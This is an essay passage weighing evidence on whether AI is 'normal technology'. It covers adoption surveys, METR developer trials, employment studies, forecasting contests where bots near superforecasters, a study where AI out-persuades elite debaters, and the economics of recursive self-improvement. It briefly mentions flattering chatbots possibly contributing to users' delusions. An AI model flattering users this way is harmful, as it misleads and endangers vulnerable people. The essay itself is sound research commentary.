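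Hours of use give a more modest picture. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly use AI, but the average is only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who created the Real-Time Population Survey, asked workers how much time AI saved them. In November 2024, users estimated that they saved 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Most workers did not use AI, so the saving across the whole workforce was much smaller:

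saving across all workers = share of workers who use AI × average share of hours that users save

Bick and his colleagues estimate that the time saved by using AI equals 1.4% of all working hours. If the 41% who reported using AI for work a year later each saved as much time as the earlier users, the total would be 2.2%. This is an upper estimate of the extra output, since an employee who finishes early may take a longer break.

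Even fewer businesses have reorganised their work around AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations, or 15% of all those surveyed. But businesses are starting to use AI for more serious work. The share of users applying it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while its use for writing marketing copy declined. About 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees should use it.

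"Fully integrated" is also the owners' description. A factory owner who had swapped a steam engine for an electric motor could have said electricity was fully integrated, long before the assembly line. So it is fair to call the spread of access to AI "fastest ever" and the change within organisations "slow". Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about organisational change, and these surveys are consistent with it so far.

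### What customers pay for

Revenue is the strongest evidence of rapid uptake, because people who only try a free chatbot don't contribute to it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The 2026 figures are unaudited, and annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which overstates the year's actual sales when revenue is rising fast.

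Even if these reports are roughly right, revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. Some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and others are experimenting. But few companies would keep increasing their spending at this rate on something they found useless, and the revenue figures are harder to reconcile with the normal technology view than any survey is. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the spending reflects early adoption in a few industries, mainly software. The best public data on what customers do with AI partly support this.

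For the Anthropic Economic Index, Appel and colleagues used Claude to classify a million conversations on Claude.ai and a large sample of traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations, by far the largest share. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. About 77% of business uses counted as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai.

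Automation here describes how a person or program interacts with Claude, not whether Claude replaced a worker. The rise in delegation could come from better models or from users who had learned to trust them, and Appel and colleagues couldn't separate the two. Part of the rise could also come from Anthropic's switch to a newer model for classifying the conversations. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the old model, the overall share of automation was 45% instead of 49%, so most of the result remained.

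Companies were not very sensitive to price, and their most common uses of AI tended to cost more than the rarer ones. If cost isn't the main obstacle to adoption, falling prices alone will not speed it up much. Complex uses also depended on giving the model the right information, which some firms would first have to collect from scattered systems and from what their employees know. Reorganising a company's information in this way is the kind of slow, expensive adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

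Use is also very uneven across countries. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Scores are strongly linked to income, though they cover only Claude, and people in some countries may prefer a competitor.

### Developers who only felt faster

Surveys of time saved are reliable only if people know how much faster AI makes them. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether they do. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

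The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

This is strong evidence about a narrow case. The study randomly assigned when each developer could use AI, so the slowdown can't be due to developers saving AI for their hardest tasks. But 16 people is a small sample, and they knew their projects so well that an early-2025 model could help them little. A newcomer to the same code might have gained a great deal. The gap between the developers' beliefs about AI's effect and the measured effect is probably the more lasting result. It is a reason to discount other self-reports, such as the Goldman Sachs survey in which 93% of AI users said AI had helped their business.

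METR began a second, larger experiment later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, and METR also considered the results unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

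Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it will show no saving at all. When developers run several agents at once, it is also unclear how much time they spend on each task. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't say by how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

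The developers' reluctance is informative, but the first trial showed that people can be keen on a tool that slows them down. To measure the effect of current tools, researchers have had to rely more on records of what developers produce.

### More code and few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's summary, coding activity rose by up to 180%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in a smaller study of mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before. The gain shrinks at each step from writing code to giving people software they want.

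The human bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are only one possible explanation. Agents may write longer code than people would for the same feature, in which case counting lines of code overstates the gain. Each release may contain more than it used to. Developers may also spend the time they save on internal tools that are never publicly released.

The lack of extra app use is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have limited time to spend on their phones and new apps mostly take attention away from other apps. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, and they think there is much more room for growth in business software, which can automate processes that people now carry out by hand.

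Some of the extra code also creates work later. In the volunteers' projects that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, code that an agent wrote and developers did not review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The volunteers may not be typical, but a company that counted only new features would miss the work of fixing such flaws.

A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain for an industry if it lasted, and it is far larger than anything executives report for their firms as a whole. Nine out of ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. AI has advanced furthest in software, and most firms develop little software.

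### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Several companies have said AI allowed them to cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor examined such claims in software and found another explanation each time. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, which its founder, Jack Dorsey, connected to recent improvements in AI models. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, citing AI, after an activist investor demanded savings. Around 150 of those jobs were in its augmented-reality division, whereas cuts due to coding agents should have fallen on programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May and the press blamed AI, its chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

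Executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to disclose whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for layoffs affecting 46 of about 25,000 workers.

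The New York figure probably understates AI's role, since a company risks bad publicity by ticking the box and gains nothing. In another survey, of over 1,000 executives around the world, only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 39% had made smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. They may be right, but the workers still lost their jobs, and a theory about how technology affects employment should include the effects of managers' expectations.

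Layoff counts also miss most of the effect. Dismissing people costs money and loses their knowledge of the business, so a firm that needs fewer workers will usually hire less and wait for people to leave. When Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in April, it also cancelled 6,000 open positions (Collie, 2026, *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*), which a count of layoffs would not include.

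### Employment of software engineers

If AI were replacing skilled workers in large numbers, the effect would probably appear first in software engineering, because AI models are especially good at coding, developers adopted them early, and few regulations limit their use.

Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that software developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to about $148,000. This rules out a collapse but not a smaller effect, because tech companies hired heavily after 2021 for other reasons, and there might have been even more developers without AI.

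According to Narayanan and Kapoor, economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that employment of people with coding skills has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave employment in this group roughly 8% or 9% lower than otherwise. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so some of the shortfall may be people who started their own businesses. It also depends on how well the economists could predict employment without AI just after an unusual boom.

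Hindustan Times' *The tech jobs bust is real. Don't blame AI (yet)*, from April 2026, makes the best case that something other than AI caused the decline in tech jobs. Technology companies' share of American employment fell from 2.5% in late 2022 to 2.3%, leaving more than 500,000 fewer jobs than the earlier trend implied. The article's analysis found that tech employment in all seven rich countries studied grew rapidly before 2022, then stagnated or declined. The AI tools of 2022 were far too weak to replace a programmer, although the turning point coincided with ChatGPT's release. Claude Code, which plausibly could replace one, appeared only in February 2025. Tech employment was also weak for years after the dotcom crash of 2000, when AI clearly wasn't responsible.

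This argument from timing is persuasive for 2023 and 2024. It weakens the longer capable coding agents are in wide use, so data from 2026 onwards will be more informative.

Most software engineers work outside the software industry, so the falling share of tech jobs doesn't contradict Lemire's figures. Rob Collie's consultancy hired its first developer in 2026, while the tech giants were cutting back. This is only one company, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern if cheaper software leads ordinary businesses to commission more of it.

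IT Brew's *'AI code apocalypse' hasn't hit engineers as hard* reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire that also fit a shift in demand. Hiring at large tech companies has fallen 25% since 2019, but hiring of engineers only 11%. If AI's coding ability were the main reason companies needed fewer people, engineers should have fared worst. Among engineers, the share who specialise in the visible part of websites and apps fell by about a quarter between early 2022 and early 2026, since AI helps generalists do this work.

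Translation provides a longer record than software. In his keynote in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. There is almost no limit to how much text people might want translated. A steady headcount doesn't show whether pay has fallen or the work has become duller, such as correcting a machine's drafts.

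### Young workers in the United States and workers in Denmark

The clearest sign of harm to employment is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Among software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap for young workers at 19% but still found no widespread displacement.

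Their explanation is that AI can replace what graduates learn from books more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job. The pattern of losses supports this, since they were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and were small or absent where people use it to help them work.

Several other causes could produce a similar pattern. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and tech companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a shock that hit all of a firm's employees equally can't explain their result. But a firm that had hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might have stopped hiring them with or without AI. According to SignalFire, large tech companies hired 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. Part of that decline must come from something other than AI, since many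 of these companies were already cutting back before AI could do much of a graduate's job.

Payroll data of this kind record a worker's occupation but not whether she uses AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) collected that information in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2023 and 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, teaching and journalism. They matched the answers with government records of hours and earnings.

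"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but only 3% to 7% of that saving reached them as higher pay. About 8% of workers also had new tasks because of AI, including some teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

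The American and Danish results conflict less than they first appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, so their averages mostly leave out graduates who were never hired. A fall in employment among young workers can also barely change an occupation's total employment. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs and their employment drops by 13%, that alone lowers the total by only about 1%. The most likely reading is that AI has had almost no effect on most workers so far, but has contributed to young people's difficulties in a few occupations, though how much is uncertain.

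The Danish study is still strong evidence against large early effects, because it links AI use to outcomes for the people who used it. It is also the most dated of the studies, because its last survey came before reasoning models and coding agents were in wide use.

### Why early data fit both theories

All of this evidence is dated, because companies release several better models in the time researchers need to collect data and publish. METR's first trial tested tools from early 2025, and Yotzov and colleagues asked about three years that began soon after ChatGPT's release. Their results can show that those models did not transform the economy quickly, but not what later models will do once firms have had as long to use them.

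Both theories also predict small effects on the whole economy at this stage. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to a country's output this year, and that this effect either grows by 0.1 percentage points every year or doubles every year. After two years, AI would add 0.3% to output in the first case and 0.4% in the second. That difference is too small for national statistics to detect, so the first two years of data wouldn't show which path the economy was on. After eight years, AI would add 0.9% in the first case and almost 26% in the second.

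The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect something closer to the slow path. They predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees at such firms expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Firms have predicted their own use of AI well, which makes the executives' forecasts somewhat more credible. But those earlier predictions looked only six months ahead, and it is much easier for firms to predict whether they will buy a tool than what it will do. If productivity at these firms rises several times faster than the executives predict, and does so in industries other than software, the comparison with electricity will start to look wrong well before the three years are over.

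## How each side's predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast spans decades, so nobody can test it yet. In their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also made narrower predictions as ways to tell whether AI is behaving like normal technology, and two of these are specific enough to test now. One is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest".

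Scott Alexander quotes the reasoning behind both predictions in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where human limitations let computers far surpass people. They expect much of the error in forecasting and persuasion to be irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and they think people are already close to the lowest achievable error.

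A clear and repeated AI victory would refute both predictions, but because neither has a deadline and the next model might win, a draw can't confirm them.

### AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which Rabanser and colleagues also used to check agents' confidence. For a forecast of 80%:

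- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Anyone can score well on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so scores are mainly useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions or questions of similar difficulty.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of the overall score comes from questions that software generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting websites, which more often concern one-off events. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the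 best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026.

They seem to have done so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore didn't detect a difference, but this doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

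The human predictions in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made them in 2024, so AI systems are still being compared with how well people forecast then. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The institute has to estimate how its superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

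Forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, found that after allowing for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price they had been given, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Cassi's system was the first publicly named system to rank above the superforecasters on these questions, but if neither clearly improves on the price, the ranking is weak evidence of who has better judgment.

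### The Metaculus tournaments

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. A typical Cup has about fifty questions, and this one's included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

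The Cup is a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human entrants compete as individuals and may not be the best in the world. Luck also matters a lot with so few questions. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring Cup but was 40th partway through the summer one.

Metaculus runs a better test in a separate series called FutureEval. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters (Pros) into a team forecast, and does the same for the ten best bots. The bots can't see the Pros' answers, and nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made. Using unknown outcomes avoids a common flaw in earlier claims of AI superiority, which relied on questions about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests.

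The Pros have finished ahead in all six seasons in which the two teams met, but their lead has almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Metaculus found that they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the most recent season, far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros have fared better. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

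The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially in teams, has held as worded. No team of bots has yet beaten the Pros at all. The questions range from Tesla's deliveries to disease outbreaks, and most are not about geopolitics. But one would also expect a tie if AI were passing through the human level on its way up, and the bots closed almost the entire gap in under a year.

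The bots' demonstrated skill is also fairly narrow. Nearly all of these questions resolve within months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Advisers to governments and companies often need answers to such questions, and experts Alexander consulted in November thought top superforecasters were still better than AI at answering them.

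### Whether human forecasters are near the limit

A little algebra shows what irreducible error means. Suppose p is the best probability anyone could give an event from the available evidence, and f is the probability a forecaster gives it. On average:

expected Brier score = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is the irreducible error. If p is 70% and the forecaster says 80%, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster would score 0.21, so a superintelligent AI could barely improve on this person. If the forecaster had said 30%, the expected score would be 0.37, leaving a lot of room for improvement. Nobody knows the true p for an election or a war, so we can only find out whether it's possible to beat the best human forecasters if someone does it.

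Alexander's original objection, which AI as Normal Technology quotes, was that human intelligence evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded getting the best possible Brier score, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them. They think human ability comes far more from tools and training than from biology, and they don't regard the irreducible error as fixed, since better polls make better forecasts possible. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly everything useful from the evidence.

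They are right that the savanna argument doesn't apply to this claim, but they give little evidence for it, and there are some reasons to doubt it. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Most people were evidently far from the limit, though the very best might have been close to it.

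The current bots also have obvious faults. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports that they can't read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters make. If the bots can tie with the best people despite these faults, they may do better once the faults are fixed, though the gain would be small if the faults barely affect accuracy.

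Betting profits suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which shows that market prices contained mistakes an AI could find. This is consistent with the ForecastBench result that nobody clearly beat the market price, because a gambler can bet only on the few markets that look wrong, while ForecastBench scores the others too. Alexander attributes much of the profit to speed and diligence, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and bots that lost money get less attention.

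The phrase "simple automated tools" could make the prediction hard to test later. Top forecasters already use AI for research, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress in AI to improve both sides of the comparison. But a team that can consult an AI superforecaster can always match it by copying its answer, so the prediction can hardly fail unless the phrase excludes such tools.

Alexander says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others and has not found a decisive refutation. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year of his July 2026 post and a decisive answer within two years. If AI levels off near the skill of the best human forecasters, he would take that as a sign that they may be right about other skills too.

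### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much less favourable to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

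The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debating champions. One group had finished in roughly the top tenth of a 1,154-entrant persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

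| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

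Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's advantage likely came from writing faster and at greater length. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI began almost instantly and wrote 294 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information, and perhaps not through deeper insight into people.

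In the final experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise real donations for Save the Children, and was more than three times as effective as they were. This result matters because people often express an opinion in a survey without acting on it, and here they gave money.

None of these experiments tests exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People who change their minds about a policy aren't acting against their own interest. A donation does leave the donor poorer, but most people who give to a children's charity would say they had done something they valued. A direct test would have to compare AI with skilled con artists at talking people into harming themselves, which would be hard to do ethically.

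The reasoning behind it has done badly, however. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as an area where people are close to the limit, but an AI did much better than the best debaters the researchers could recruit. Persuasion also resembles chess more than they thought, since speed gave the AI a decisive advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the experiments were all in text, where typing speed counts, and that a canvasser may do much better in person. They could add that a debater with an AI drafting tool might catch up. Both are reasonable limits on the result, but a great deal of political and commercial persuasion now happens in text, and a debater who caught up with a drafting tool would still be relying on AI for the advantage.

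If this prediction failed, it would not directly damage the claim that AI changes the economy slowly, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that claim doesn't depend on it. But it would weaken their view that the barriers to adoption lie outside AI's reach. The AI Futures Project expects very capable AI to help persuade officials to remove regulations, and a system that can out-argue world champions makes this easier to imagine. Still, a regulator who spends months on a decision, with lawyers and rivals arguing the other side, is much harder to persuade than someone in a 14-minute chat.

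### *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's earlier essay

The central events of *AI 2027* were not yet due at the start of December 2026, so the scenario can't be given a final grade either. Between April and November 2025, three of its co-authors moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. That is a substantial change, and it suggests that even people who found the scenario plausible now think its pace was too fast. It doesn't refute the scenario, because a median is only the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not, and someone with a median of 2030 can still give 2027 a serious chance.

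Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", written before ChatGPT existed, is an older forecast with a clearer result. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were overall not even in the right direction. They report that Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects in a podcast discussion with one of them.

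Praise from an opponent is good evidence that the technical forecast was impressive. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and some of their forecasts would have looked prescient by luck. This essay became famous partly because it turned out well. The concession about social effects is more informative, because it applies to the same author, the same essay and the same five years. The understanding that let Kokotajlo foresee the technology was not enough to predict what people would do with it.

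His record is also a reason for caution about *AI 2027*, which forecasts both AI capabilities and a long series of political and military consequences. If he is better at forecasting capabilities, the scenario's account of AI research deserves much more weight than its account of how governments respond.

### Forecasts by experts and the public

Most predictions about AI come from neither camp, and general forecasters have mostly expected too little progress. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results followed that autumn. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower scores are better).

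Metaculus forecasters were also too cautious about AI's progress in forecasting itself. In July, they put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%, and one won it two months later.

Such misses may be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they appear. Events to which good forecasters give a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Five such events would all happen only about once in three million times if they were independent, but advances in AI are not. If one unexpectedly fruitful training method leads to breakthroughs in mathematics, coding and forecasting, five surprises may be little more evidence of poor forecasting than one. Alexander reports that some experts take this view and expect forecasts of AI to be about right in future. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting a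 little, works badly for a technology that is improving exponentially.

Specialists may have done better, though the evidence is thin. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Alexander says AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting AI in particular, but he has an interest in that claim, since he counts many safety advocates among those experts and belongs to their movement himself.

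Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but the way they have changed is informative. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before, and the median for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. On Metaculus, estimates for AGI fell from around 50 years away to around five. Someone who expects to revise a forecast in a particular direction should revise it now, so a long series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that forecasters keep reacting too slowly. Not everyone has moved the same way, as *AI 2027*'s co-authors show. A median that can shift by 13 years in one year is also too unstable to plan around.

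### Capability, impact and measured trends

Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society, and the record so far supports them. Kokotajlo's essay is the clearest example. They add that most observers did not foresee how many people would form attachments to AI companions, or that flattering chatbots might contribute to delusions. They also say that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025, when they were writing. An AI that is very good at changing minds in persuasion experiments won't necessarily change an election, because campaigns have to get voters to talk to it, and their opponents can use it too.

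This pattern is also a problem for the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's social effects even three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", yet they predict that its transformative effects will take decades. Both can be true if the pace of change is easier to foresee than its content. Someone in 1900 could have known that factories would take many years to reorganise around electricity without knowing what they would produce. But the claim about pace then has to rest on the historical precedents, since neither side has a long record of correct forecasts about AI's economic effects.

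General forecasters have been too cautious about AI capability, while *AI 2027* was probably too bold. Forecasts that extended a measured trend often did well. The Forecasting Research Institute's projection that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026 was off by only a few months. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that standard AI models would pass its community of forecasters by April and its Pros by mid-2027. In May, the models were still approaching the community's level, so the first date was a little early.

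Some forecasts of impact have been just as good. American firms predicted their own use of AI six months ahead almost exactly, and they too were extending a series measured every two weeks. It may therefore be more useful to distinguish quantities that have a steady measured trend, such as benchmark scores and the share of firms using AI, from events that don't. Forecasters of every kind have found it hard to predict events such as a famous proof, a political backlash or the reorganisation of an industry. The two camps disagree mostly about events of this kind, including when AI systems could take over AI research.

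## AI systems that do AI research

In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said the normal technology view holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had made the bolder claim, in a guide in the same publication, that their account would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities. Under the newer wording, their forecast depends much more on whether AI can take over AI research.

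### What recursive self-improvement means

People use the term for very different achievements. At one extreme, Narayanan says, a language model suggests many small changes to an AI system's design, and software tests them and keeps whatever works. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are the settings developers adjust when training a model) and notes that automated tools for it have existed for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the whole research community, hundreds of thousands of people worldwide.

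Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mostly avoid the term and distinguish automation from acceleration. AI research is automatable once AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. Progress is self-sustaining if it keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power. The mathematician I. J. Good treated the two as nearly the same in 1965, when he argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't follow if ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

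### The feedback loop

AI systems speed up AI research through a feedback loop. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. For example, matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. Better algorithms and more computing power produce a more capable model, which helps researchers write code and run experiments, so they find the next improvement sooner.

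The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research weakens as further advances become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Limited computing power and time also weaken the loop. An agent might propose a hundred experiments in an hour, but each one needs chips, and some take weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

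Progress accelerates by itself only if each gain in capability leads, through better research, to a larger one. In simplified form, the condition is:

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%, and it is low when new ideas are hard to find. The number b is how much more productive research becomes with one extra point on the ECI, the capability index built from many benchmarks, and b is low when people, chips or waiting time hold research back. The number c converts gains in algorithmic efficiency back into ECI points.

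Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *a* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They put *b* at 0.09, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which they estimate to mean that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. The product of *a*, *b* and *c* is about 0.6.

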